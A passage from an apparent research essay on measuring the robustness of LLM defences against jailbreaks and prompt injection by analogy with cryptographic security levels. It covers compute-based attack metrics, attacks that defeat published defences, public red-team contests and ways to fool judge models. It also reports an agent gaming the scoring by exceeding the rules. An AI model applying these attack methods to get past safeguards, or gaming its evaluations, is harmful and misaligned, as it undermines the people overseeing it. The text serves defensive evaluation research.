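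They run an attack on m requests and stop work on each one when the judge finds a harmful answer. Let B be the query budget, the largest number of steps allowed per request. The empirical risk is the share of requests that succeed within it:

R(B) = (1/m) Σ_i 1[request i succeeds within B steps]

The bracketed term is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The average compute is

C(B) = (1/m) Σ_i Σ_(t=1 to min(B, t_i)) c(t)

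where c(t) is the cost of step t in FLOPs and t_i is the step at which request i first succeeds, or B if it never does. Raising B one step at a time traces a curve, with compute on the horizontal axis and risk on the vertical. The compute to 50% risk is the point at which half the requests have succeeded:

C_50 = min{C(B) : R(B) ≥ 0.5}

For example, suppose each step takes 10 TFLOPs and there are four requests. One succeeds at step 1, one succeeds at step 3, and the other two never succeed. With B = 3, the risk is 0.5 and the average compute is (10 + 30 + 30 + 30)/4 = 25 TFLOPs. The average includes the failures, which a real attacker also has to spend compute on. The compute per successful request is therefore 50 TFLOPs.

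Ehghaghi and colleagues tested ten models with three attacks: GCG, PAIR and templates. PAIR uses a second model to rewrite the prompt, and templates disguise the request in one of eight stock ways. One of the models was Tulu3, an open 8-billion-parameter model whose developers published a version after each stage of training. These are the results for the final version, called RLVR, on 200 HarmBench requests.

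| Attack | Compute to 50% risk (TFLOPs) | In FLOPs, as a power of two | Success rate after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 503.6 | 2^48.8 | 54% |
| PAIR | 72.4 | 2^46.0 | 79% |
| Templates | 25.7 | 2^44.5 | 90% |

A scheme's security level is the work required by the best known attack, so by analogy this model's level is near 44.5 bits. An evaluator who had run only GCG would have overestimated the work needed to break the model by a factor of 20. The templates are also the simplest of the three attacks, and they don't need the model's weights.

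The order of the attacks is more trustworthy than the exact figures. According to the paper, the judge is an 8-billion-parameter model that reads at least 1,800 tokens on average. By the 2PL rule, one verdict should take about 29 TFLOPs, which is more than the reported total for the template attack. But an error of a factor of four would move the level by only two bits, on a scale where cryptographers often treat about 2^80 operations as the limit of a practical attack.

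Ehghaghi and colleagues needed half an hour to an hour on one graphics card to run the templates or PAIR on all 200 requests, and three to ten hours to run GCG. At about $3.40 an hour, the price implied by Lu's estimate, the templates cost one or two cents per request and GCG costs 5 to 17 cents. GCG is still the most expensive, but the difference is a factor of about six to ten in time, compared with 20 in FLOPs.

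The paper lists the compute to 50% risk as infinite for some models because the attack did not reach 50% within ten steps. "More than ten steps" would be more accurate. For example, GCG's value is infinite on an earlier copy of Tulu3, although it had already succeeded on 31% of requests by the tenth step. The test ran 128 candidates per step, or 1,280 in total, compared with 256,000 in standard GCG.

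The paper makes a related mistake about suffixes transferred from a small open model to a larger one. These worked on 15% of requests, and the paper concludes that the attack would never reach 50% "regardless of the attack budget". The curve had levelled off, which is some evidence for this, but a ten-step test can't establish it.

The three attacks also don't include any designed for the particular model, as Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge. Like every security level, the 44.5-bit figure can only fall as people find better attacks.

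### Looking for something that works like key length

Model size is one candidate for a security parameter, since a developer can choose it and larger models might resist attacks better. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested this on three sizes of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open models. GCG needed 20 TFLOPs to reach 50% risk on the model with 0.5 billion parameters and 400 TFLOPs on the one with 7 billion. The compute needed for the template attack rose only from 8.2 to 22.8 TFLOPs.

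The larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so the developer would need about 15 times as much computation for every ordinary answer to make the cheapest attack 2.8 times more expensive. A security parameter is supposed to increase the attacker's work by a larger factor than the defender's.

More safety training can make some attacks harder and others easier. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a 4-billion-parameter model given extra reinforcement learning for safety. This training increased the compute needed for the template attack by 16% and for PAIR by 43%. But GCG, which had not reached 50% risk on the original model, reached it on the SafeRL version at 189 TFLOPs. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the training used natural-language attacks and did not prepare the model for GCG's odd strings of tokens.

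In Tulu3, the first stage of post-training raised the compute needed for the template attack from 9.2 to 52.4 TFLOPs. The next two stages, which the developers used to improve the model in other ways, lowered it to 40.9 and then 25.7. A developer who measured the defence after the first stage but released the model after the last would have claimed that an attack needed about twice as much compute as it did.

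The compute an attack needs also depends on the request. On Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, the compute the template attack needed to reach 50% risk varied by a factor of about five between categories of harm, with harassment among the best protected and cybercrime among the worst. An average could therefore hide a weakness in the category that worries the developer most. AES doesn't have this problem, because a key is equally hard to find whatever message it protects.

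### How repetition erodes a low success rate

If an attack has a 1% chance of success per try, the chance that it succeeds at least once is 63% over 100 independent tries and 95% over 300. For a chance p per try, the chance of at least one success in k independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is small, reaching 95% takes about 3/p tries.

A defence that cuts the attack success rate p from 1% to 0.1% means the attacker needs ten times as many attempts on average, which a cryptographer would call a gain of 3.3 bits. Each extra bit of key length doubles the work of a key search with almost no extra work for the user, so adding four bits to a key would increase the attacker's work by more than this defence does. Evaluators also can't confirm very low values of p by testing, and a rate of one in 2^80 is far too low to measure.

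The calculation assumes that the tries are independent and that every request is equally vulnerable. Suppose half the requests succeed on 2% of tries and the other half never do. The average is still 1%, but after 300 tries per request, just under 50% of requests will have succeeded at least once, and more tries can't raise that share above 50%. Organisers should therefore run the repeated attempts and plot the results, as in a risk-compute curve, instead of extrapolating from one try per request.

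### Discounting successes that take many steps

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, propose a simpler measure that keeps a single score but reduces the credit for slow attacks. They are less concerned with computation than with contact between the attacker and the model, since each extra call gives the company running it another chance to notice and intervene. The score for request i is

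z_i = max(0, s_i − c(k_i/K)²)

Here s_i is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, k_i is the number of extra steps after the first, and K is the maximum. The cost-weighted attack success rate is the average of these scores. Menon and Cheng set c to 0.2, so an attack that succeeds on the first step scores 1, one that succeeds halfway through its budget scores 0.95, and one that needs the whole budget scores 0.8.

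Three attacks were tested on 100 requests. GCG ran for 250 steps, PAIR for 20, and PAP, which rewrites the request to make it more persuasive, for one. The table gives the ordinary success rate, then the cost-weighted one.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | PAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 54.0% → 45.3% | 17.0% → 13.6% | 16.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.0% → 39.0% | 31.0% → 24.8% | 25.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 53.0% → 45.1% | 60.0% → 48.0% | 60.8% |

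Reporting the number of calls is a good idea, but this score does not do it well. Menon and Cheng let PAIR use its full budget every time, so every PAIR result falls by exactly 20%, regardless of how quickly PAIR succeeded. The score also counts each attack's steps relative to that attack's own maximum, so PAIR loses more for 20 steps than GCG loses for most of its 250. Each GCG step also seems to count only once, although it runs many candidates through the model.

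The choice of c can decide which attack looks better. On Mistral, PAIR has the higher ordinary success rate, but PAP scores 0.2 percentage points higher after the discount. If c were 0.19 instead of 0.2, PAIR would still score higher. Menon and Cheng give no reason for choosing 0.2, and no value would suit every deployment.

The formula also ignores how many steps a failed attack took, scoring it zero whether it took one or 250. Average compute includes those steps. For a public round, success rates at several query budgets would be more useful than a discounted score, because readers could decide how much each call should count.

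### Whether attack cost should count as security

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to find out whether defences worked, not how much computation it took to break them. They accept that a defence can rely on computational difficulty, as ciphers do, but argue that a defence that a cluster of graphics cards can break in 24 hours "should not be viewed as providing true complexity-theoretic security".

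Ehghaghi and colleagues think defenders should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers, instead of pursuing perfect robustness. An attacker with a limited budget will choose the attack with the best return and give up if none is worth the price. On this view, a defence that makes jailbreaks 100 times more expensive could be as useful as one that makes them succeed less often.

Cryptographic practice mostly supports Nasr and colleagues. Cryptographers already regard 1,024-bit RSA keys as obsolete, even though factoring one would take about 900 GPU-years by the earlier extrapolation. That is far more than the quarter of a GPU-year that a cluster of 100 cards provides in a day, for roughly $8,000. But cryptographers can be this strict because longer keys are only a small burden on users. LLM developers held to the same standard would probably reject every defence they have,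 including ones that stop most casual misuse.

How much a price deters people depends on what they want. Few would spend $8,000 to get a model to write an insult, but a criminal group might well spend it on help with a profitable fraud, and a terrorist group on help with a weapon. Price is also a weaker deterrent for the most serious harms because only one person has to pay. Once somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, everyone else can use it almost for free until the developer blocks it, which isn't possible on a model with open weights.

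The measurements so far also give little support to cost-based evaluators. A high enough price would deter some attackers, as these evaluators argue, but one or two cents per request is too low. Their curves are more useful for comparing defences or checking whether a new version of a model has become cheaper to attack. A public round could combine both views by setting a generous budget to decide whether a defence has failed and publishing the curve to show how soon it did.

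The illustrative claim for circuit breakers allows an hour of computing, which is fairly generous by these standards. If a card performs 100 TFLOPs of useful work per second, an hour provides 360,000 TFLOPs. That is about 700 times what GCG needed to reach 50% risk on the final copy of Tulu3 and 14,000 times what the templates needed.

### Rate limits and account bans

A company that offers its model only through an interface can limit how often each customer uses it and ban those who seem to be attacking it. Both measures affect how much time and how many accounts an attacker needs. With a limit of 100 queries a day per account, the 300 tries in the earlier example would take three days on one account or less than a day on ten.

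Bans can have a larger effect. Suppose each try has a 1% chance of success and each failure has a 1% chance of getting the account banned. The attacker then has about a 50% chance of succeeding before losing the account. If 10% of failures lead to a ban, that chance falls to 9%, and the attacker will need about 11 accounts on average. This is a very small obstacle if opening an account takes only an email address, but it may be a large one if the company verifies customers' identities.

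A stricter ban policy is perhaps the closest thing a developer has to a security parameter, but under it the company will ban some innocent users. Its benefit is also uncertain. Menon and Cheng did not test any detection system, and a good jailbreak may be hard to detect because it looks like an ordinary request. An attacker can avoid most of the risk of a ban by developing the attack on an open model and sending only the finished prompt to the closed one.

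These measures don't protect a model with open weights, so a claim about such a model shouldn't rely on them. For a closed product, the organisers need to decide whether they are testing the model or the whole service. To test the model, they should exempt contestants from the limits and bans. To test the service, they should keep both in place and specify how many accounts each team may open.

They should also say whether the query budget applies to each attacker or to all attackers combined. If an attack works once in 10,000 independent tries, a person with 100 queries has a 1% chance of finding it. If 500 people have 100 queries each, there is a 99% chance that at least one of them will find it.

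## Choosing attackers and running the public contest

The result of a test depends on who the attackers are and how they search, as well as on their budget. Many designers use a fixed set of old prompts instead of live attackers. This is cheap and lets anyone repeat the test, but the attack success rate tends to be close to zero whether or not the defence works.

### Why fixed test sets fail

AgentDojo is a benchmark that gives an AI agent office tasks, such as listing who will attend a meeting, and plants an attacker's instruction in something the agent reads. It includes a standard template for these instructions. When Nasr and colleagues tried the template on GPT-5 Mini, an OpenAI model, it never worked, either without an added defence or with any of seven defences added. A designer who used the template to test one of the seven on this model could have reported an attack success rate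 of 0%, even though the defence made no difference to that result. An attack that adjusted to the model's responses succeeded in 75% of scenarios without an added defence and in 47% to 81% with one.

Public templates probably stop working because developers can train models and filters on them. In other areas of machine learning, a system overfitted to known cases is still useful for those cases, but an attacker who finds that a filter blocks one wording will try another.

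*AgentDyn* (2026) reports that three such templates succeeded at most 5% of the time on GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attacks designed by hand for each scenario did only slightly better, at 2.1% to 5.6%. *AgentDyn* takes this as evidence that attacks have fallen behind defences. But its handmade attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time on GPT-5 Mini, the model on which Nasr and colleagues reached 75%. The two tests used different tasks, which may explain some of the gap, but the handmade attacks were probably weak.

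### Attacks that adapt to the defence

In their October 2025 study of twelve defences, Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack. Each repeatedly generates inputs, scores the system's responses, and uses the best inputs to generate better ones.

The gradient attack was GCG. In the reinforcement learning attack, a second language model with no safety training proposed inputs after being given the designers' paper on how the defence works. It had five tries per session, with the response and score shown after each, and 32 sessions per request. It was then trained to produce more inputs like those that scored well. The search attack kept a pool of past attempts and, instead of training a model, prompted Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to improve on some of them, stopping after 800 queries. The fourth attack was an online contest with more than 500 human participants.

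The table gives the main automated result for each defence.

| Defence | What it does | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text and tells the model to focus on it | Search | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Search | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit breakers | Reroutes harmful representations | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
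| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter suspicious text | Search | At least 90% each |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks that a model can still repeat a hidden string | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
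| MELON | Runs the agent again on a neutral task and compares its actions | Search | 95% |

The team chose the attack it expected to work best on each defence and used different test requests, so the table doesn't rank the defences.

Schwinn and Geisler had already broken circuit breakers on every request, but they used vectors that a user cannot type. The reinforcement learning attack did the same with ordinary text. It still needed more access than a chat window gives, because its score depended partly on the probability that the target model assigned to a harmful answer. The score also included the HarmBench classifier's output, so the attacking model could have learned to fool the classifier instead of the defence. It found a similar shortcut against StruQ, raising its score by repeating a phrase many times. The team checked all the attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

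MELON's results show how much an attacker's knowledge of the defence can matter. On Llama 3.3, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without any such knowledge and 95% of the time with access to the paper and code.

Nasr and colleagues left out one promising group of defences against prompt injection. These defences set the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, so an injected instruction would certainly have failed in most of the scenarios. They suit only some tasks, because an agent often needs to read something before it can decide what to do.

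*AutoDojo* (2026), an automated test of ten defences, also found that some designs withstand attack. Five of the ten had kept the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack near zero on an agent that used GPT-4o mini. An adaptive attack succeeded against four of those five but not against Progent, which restricts what the agent may do. This is encouraging for prompt injection, but it's harder to see how such designs would stop jailbreaks, where the harmful request comes from the user and there may be no untrusted text to isolate.

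Derya and Sunar re-tested JBShield in 2026 and got past its detector about half the time. With JBShield's mitigation switched on, their attack still succeeded up to 30.7% of the time. Varying the number of calibration examples from 10 to 50 made essentially no difference.

Derya and Sunar also built a replacement, which measures how closely the model's internal state aligns with the direction associated with refusal, at several layers and token positions, and flags prompts with an unusual pattern. An attacker has to suppress the refusal while imitating the pattern of a harmless prompt. Derya and Sunar attacked their own design with full knowledge of it and succeeded 7% of the time, using 13 times as much computation. This test is more demanding than most designers run, but it still depends on the designers' ability to think of attacks.

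### People and automated search

The human contest and the search attack shared 29 scenarios. In each one, at least one person succeeded, while search succeeded in 69% of them even after 800 queries. People also needed fewer queries, with the best participant taking as few as 50.

In this comparison, hundreds of people could attempt a scenario and any one success counted, whereas the search attack ran once. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, only about two scenarios more than search, and the other two did worse than search. The human advantage therefore seems to come mostly from having many people with different ideas, which is a good reason to open a contest to the public.

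The human success rates per attempt are harder to interpret. Participants succeeded on 9.3% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence and on 23.8% with the PromptGuard filter added. This is probably because different people attempted the two challenges, or because participants brought attacks that had already worked elsewhere. The filter is unlikely to have made the model easier to attack.

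### Public contests so far

The contest most like a cryptographic competition took place in 2024 at SaTML, a machine learning security conference. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes how teams first built defences to stop a model from revealing a secret string, then attacked one another's. Each defence could combine written instructions, a Python filter and a filter that used another language model. Teams submitted 72 defences, and the organisers accepted 44 after checking that the models could still answer ordinary questions.

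Attackers could practise freely against each defence with random secrets. For scoring, the organisers fixed the secret and limited the number of attempts. An attacker succeeded by naming the secret, so nobody had to judge whether an answer was harmful. Attackers got past every defence at least once across 137,063 conversations.

All three winning defences used fake secrets as decoys. Attackers often guessed, usually correctly, that other teams had done the same things they had. Two teams finished in the top three for both defence and attack. About 15% of the successful conversations took four or more messages from the attacker, so a contest that allowed only one message would have missed some of them.

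Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two contests for a single defence. The classifiers filter a model's input and output, and are trained on artificial examples that follow a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The first contest was a bounty that offered up to $15,000 for one jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and nobody succeeded. However, the prototype they attacked refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run.

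Anthropic then opened a week-long public demo with eight questions about chemical weapons. It counted as participants only the 339 people who got past at least one question, and they held more than 300,000 conversations. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four teams did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout, so the same defence would have appeared to survive a five-day demo. The four teams received a total of $55,000. Anthropic had announced the prizes on the third day, so the money may have helped. An automated grader also gave participants feedback that a real attacker would not have.

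*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of later versions of the system. The newest examines each answer together with the question, and uses a lightweight check of the model's internal state to decide which exchanges need closer inspection. It refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it added about 1% to the computation required, compared with 23.7% for the original. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts. Top payouts ranged from $25,000 to $35,000 across the campaigns. The testers found one attack that drew answers to more than five of the eight target questions, and none that drew answers to all eight.

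| Version | Attempts | Attacks answering more than five of eight questions |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 |
| Question and answer examined together | 226,000 | 2 |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 |
| Newest version | 198,000 | 1 |

Cunningham and colleagues call the newest version the most robust. They may be right, but the counts are small. If it were as vulnerable as the two-stage filter, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 such attacks on average, and one or none about 48% of the time. They also report that nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage filter, but that experts outside it did, using automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty's result therefore depends heavily on who takes part.

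*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger, three-week contest to attack AI agents. The contest company Gray Swan organised it, and the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, helped with the analysis. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. In most scenarios, they had to make an agent take a harmful action without revealing it in its final message to the user.

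Attackers succeeded 8,648 times, and every model failed at least once. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers succeeded against Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini in all 37. The number of successes on each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so people were not running out of attacks when the contest ended. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports a similar overall rate from an earlier month-long contest, in which participants made 1.8 million attacks on agents that used 22 models and more than 60,000 succeeded, or about 3%.

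Dziemian and colleagues then tried successful attacks on other models. Those that beat Opus worked 44% to 81% of the time on every other model in the contest, but none that beat Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Opus. Organisers who test only a weak defence therefore learn less about strong ones, while including a strong defence may also give them attacks that are useful for testing weaker ones.

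### What these contests lack compared with a NIST round

The SaTML contest was the closest of these to NIST's procedure, but its attackers couldn't see how the defences worked until afterwards. The table compares the contests on five features of a NIST round.

| Feature of a NIST round | SaTML | Nasr and colleagues | Anthropic's demo | Agent contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers can study the full design | No | No | Only a paper on the method | No; organisers hid the models' names |
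| Several designs compete | 44 defences | Five defences | One defence | 13 models |
| Organisers are independent of the designers | Yes | Mostly | No | Mostly; AI companies helped to sponsor it |
| Researchers can read the attacks | All conversations | Examples | General strategies | 95 attacks; companies and government institutes received more |
| Weak designs drop out and the rest return for another round | No | No | No | No, but later contests test newer models |

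Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human attackers full details of a defence, but they didn't tell their own participants that some models had one. Hiding this made it easier to compare models with and without a defence, but participants had to discover by trial and error what a real attacker could have read in a paper.

None of the four contests let participants compute gradients. Some of the models in the agent contest had open weights, but participants used them through a web page that gave the models false names. Participants in these contests therefore could not have found the embedding attack on circuit breakers.

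They were also much shorter than NIST's rounds, which usually last a year or more. Anthropic's demo lasted a week and the agent contest three weeks. That is long enough to try many wordings, but not to develop and publish a new method that others can build on. No organiser announced in advance how much work an attack should take. Anthropic came closest to making a claim that an attack could refute, since a single jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions would clearly count against the defence.

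Gray Swan has since run its contest regularly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists one in the last quarter of 2025 and five more by August 2026, as well as a three-week bounty for attacks on agents in commercial use. Repeating a contest with new models keeps the test current, but it doesn't show whether a particular defence improved after an attack, because the revised defence would have to be tested against the same attackers again.

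### Schneier's objection to cracking contests

Cryptographers had doubts about prize contests long before anyone ran one for a language model. In the 1990s, companies often offered large sums to anyone who could break their products, then advertised an unclaimed prize as proof of security. In *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier rejected that inference, arguing that such contests are generally unfair, that nobody controls the analysis, and that the prizes are rarely good incentives.

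The first reason still applies wherever organisers hide the design from attackers. The second applies less to contests run through an interface, because the organiser has a record of every attempt, but the organiser can't tell from it how skilled the participants were. Dziemian and colleagues identified several templates that worked across models with only small changes, and each of the four most widely applicable came from one person. The contest would have looked rather different if those four people hadn't taken part.

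The prizes are still low. Anthropic's $55,000 comes to about $15 for each of the 3,700 hours participants spent on the demo. In the earlier bounty, one full award of $15,000 would have raised the average to $5 an hour. Participants may also want recognition or enjoy the work, as cryptanalysts do, but a specialist who needs the income has better options.

*Re* (1998), a reply on the cypherpunks mailing list, added that a successful attacker might keep quiet. Someone who breaks a product before its release can often earn more by exploiting the break afterwards. This is a particular problem for defences with open weights, because attackers can work on their own computers and leave no record.

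The best reply to Schneier is that a contest can be useful even if an unclaimed prize proves little, because a successful attack is informative whoever finds it. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that contests show how models, including those that already resist known attacks, fare against people who keep adapting. Anthropic's experience supports both points. Someone might have mistaken the lack of a winner in its first bounty for proof of security, but a public demo soon produced four winners.

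NIST's competitions also avoid most of the faults on Schneier's list, since attackers have the full design, years to study it and a reputation to gain. His criticism is therefore a reason to copy more of the cryptographers' procedure than the prize alone.

### AI agents as attackers

AI agents could reduce a contest's dependence on who happens to enter. They can attack every submission for the same length of time, and don't need a prize. Two years ago they would have achieved little. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave agents the papers and code for defences of image classifiers and asked them to write working attacks. One agent broke 75% of 24 defences that experts had rewritten as teaching exercises, but only 13% of 51 real ones. The best agent on the real defences broke 21% of them.

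The researchers who assembled that benchmark found 211 suitably varied papers that described a defence and linked to code, but they could get the code running for only 46. The code for the others usually relied on outdated software or lacked instructions. A contest would waste much of its attackers' time if it accepted entries that were this hard to run.

Agents have become much better at this work. The best agents in *Claudini* outperformed the published attacks on language models, but they depended heavily on access to those attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a lowest average loss of 2.12 when it started with only GCG and internet access, compared with 0.12 when it had the whole collection. Publishing attack code after each round would therefore help agents in the next one, as it already helps people.

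*AutoRISE* (2026) adds that agents find stronger attacks when they have more freedom. An agent that could rewrite its whole attack program did better than one that chose from a library of strategies, which did better than one that could only adjust settings. The attacks it found worked across five families of models. Claude's attack on HAWK shows that agents can also find weaknesses that specialists have missed, even in cryptography, which people have studied for far longer than LLM safety.

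Organisers will have to supervise AI attackers. In one *Claudini* run, Claude ran out of real improvements and began to exploit the scoring, for example by making its suffix longer than the rules allowed. This lowered the reported loss but didn't help on test cases that Claude hadn't seen, so scoring attacks on unseen requests is a good safeguard. In another run, OpenAI's Codex noticed that Claude was working on the same computers and tried to build on its solutions.

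The finding that people beat automated search may be out of date. The search attack followed a fixed procedure and used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. A contest open to both people and current agents would show which did better among its own entries, and it would be more realistic because real attackers can use agents too.

### A schedule and rules for a round

A public round for LLM defences could combine the best parts of these contests with NIST's procedure. The timings below are illustrative. The attack periods are shorter than NIST's because a developer may replace a model within a year, but much longer than in any of the contests above.

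| Month | Stage | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| −3 to 0 | Consultation | Organisers publish draft rules, take comments and settle the attack budget |
| 0 | Submission | Each team submits a frozen system, working code, test values and a claim |
| 1 | Screening | Organisers run the code, check usefulness and let AI agents attack every entry |
| 2–7 | First attack period | Anyone may attack, and researchers may publish partial results |
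| 8 | Cut | Organisers drop the weak entries, and the other teams may submit revised versions |
| 9–14 | Second attack period | Attackers concentrate on the few that remain |
| 15 | Report | Organisers publish the results for every entry, including those that failed |

The screening month should remove the entries that don't run, refuse too much or fall to a known attack, so that people can spend their time on the rest. An entry that survives the agents would also meet the minimum standard *Claudini* proposes for any new defence.

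The rules need to cover at least the following points:

1. **Access.** Attackers get the code, a full description and, if the claim covers white-box attacks, the weights.
2. **Practice and scoring.** Attackers practise on one list of requests, and the organisers score them on another that neither they nor the designers have seen. Automated attackers submit a program, which the organisers run within the budget. People who work by hand get a fixed number of queries for each new request.
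3. **Conversations.** If a team claims that its defence withstands long conversations, attackers may send as many messages as the budget allows. Otherwise, they keep to the limit in the claim.
4. **AI agents.** Anyone may use them, provided that they report the model, the computing time and the cost. Organisers keep competing agents on separate computers.
5. **Rival teams.** Every team that submits a defence also attacks at least two others. The SaTML contest suggests that people who build defences are good at guessing how others have built theirs.
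6. **Records.** Attackers who want a prize submit a short log of what they tried and how long it took, even if they failed. Otherwise, nobody can tell an entry that resisted many attacks from one that people ignored.
7. **Repairs.** Teams change nothing during an attack period. After the cut, each revised entry faces all the earlier successful attacks before the second period begins.

The prize money should pay for effort as well as success. Suppose the organisers have $200,000. They could spend half of it hiring five specialists for 200 hours each at $100 an hour. That $100,000 is about what Anthropic spent on model usage for the HAWK attack. Each specialist would write a report whether or not they broke anything. The other half could go to successful attackers, with smaller awards for partial results, such as an attack that works on only one category of harm. Nasr and colleagues paid $200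 for the shortest successful prompt in each challenge and let others take the prize by finding a shorter one. A similar prize for the cheapest attack would give people a reason to keep working after the first break, and organisers would learn how far the cost could fall.

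## Deciding whether a defence was broken, and disclosing the attack

Anthropic's program against HAWK-256 finishes by signing a message with the recovered key, so anyone with the public key can confirm that the attack works. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, calls this kind of check extremely easy. The faster attack on seven-round AES is harder to check because it needs too much computation for anyone to run. A proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics, would help, but an expert would still have to check that it proves the right theorem.

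Attacks on LLM defences usually take few resources to run, but the results are hard to grade because someone has to read each answer and decide whether it is harmful. In a contest with hundreds of thousands of attempts, another model does most of the grading.

### How judge models err

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared the verdicts of four judge models with human labels on 596 answers to harmful requests. One judge was the HarmBench classifier, which scored both the original test of circuit breakers and the re-test. The other three were small general-purpose models given a short instruction to grade the answers. Three people labelled each answer, and a majority judged 270 of them harmful. The counts below are calculated from Gao's reported error rates.

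| Judge | Harmful answers caught (of 270) | Harmless answers flagged (of 326) | Share of all answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 263 | 52 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 175 | 41 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47 | 3 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16 | 2 | 3% |

The true share was 45%, but a researcher could report a success rate of 3% or 53% for the same answers, depending on the judge.

The three general-purpose judges have 7 billion parameters or fewer, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so a current frontier model would probably do better. The HarmBench classifier may also have had an advantage, since its developers built this set of answers to validate it. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that even state-of-the-art judges did no better than chance on average when attacks had changed the kind of text being graded. It warns that circuit breakers may make judging even less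 reliable, because they produce gibberish unlike ordinary answers. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that how easily a judge can be manipulated depends heavily on the model and on the wording of its instructions. A round that freezes its judge therefore has to freeze the judge's instructions as well.

### Fooling the judge

Gao also tested whether adding harmless text around a harmful answer could change a judge's verdict. Gao took answers that a judge had correctly labelled harmful and added text such as an opening apology or a fictional frame, leaving the harmful part unchanged. For the general-purpose judges, at least one of four such additions reversed the verdict on 57% to 100% of the answers. A single sentence of refusal at the start reversed it on 39% to 88%.

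The HarmBench classifier changed its verdict only 3.4% of the time. However, anyone can download its weights, so Gao used GCG to attack the classifier directly. In at most 50 steps, a 20-token suffix reversed 21 of 30 verdicts about which the classifier had been confident.

These tricks make harmful answers look harmless, which would suit a designer who wants a low attack success rate. If a defence merely taught a model to apologise before complying, some judges would rate it highly. A contestant would want the opposite error, where the judge calls a harmless answer harmful. Gao did not test how easily an attacker could cause this. Organisers should test the judge for both errors before a round begins. They should expect contestants to optimise against any judge whose weights are public, so such a judge's verdict shouldn't be final.

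People can be fooled too. Two annotators independently read 80 of the answers on which a judge had changed its verdict, and they agreed on 75. On review, all five disputed answers were harmful. In two of them, the opening apology had misled the annotator who called the answer harmless.

### How the errors shift a success rate

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a standard formula for the effect of such errors. Suppose that the true success rate is θ, that the judge catches a share q₁ of harmful answers, and that it correctly clears a share q₀ of harmless ones. The expected measured rate is then

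p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

The first term counts real successes that the judge catches, and the second counts false alarms. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time on both kinds of answer, and two defences each face 200 requests, with one answer per request.

| | Strong defence | Weak defence |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 20 | 160 |
| Harmful answers caught | 18 | 144 |
| Harmless answers flagged | 18 | 4 |
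| True success rate | 10% | 80% |
| Measured success rate | 18% | 74% |

The strong defence seems almost twice as vulnerable as it is, and the weak one seems slightly better. If the strong defence's designers had claimed that attackers would succeed on at most 15% of requests, it would appear to have failed.

Anyone who knows the judge's error rates can reverse the calculation:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

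For the strong defence this gives 0.08/0.8, or 10%. For judges that flag too much, Gao suggests the simpler correction of multiplying the measured rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful. But precision depends on the share of all answers that are harmful, so a figure from one set of answers can be badly wrong for another. In this example, the same judge has a precision of 50% for the strong defence and 97% for the weak one.

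*Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the threshold instead of the measurement. On Gao's data, the HarmBench classifier flagged 16% of harmless answers and caught 97% of harmful ones. At the same error rates in a round, a defence with a true success rate of exactly 15% would have a measured rate of about 28%, so a measured rate of 20% would be no reason to reject the claim.

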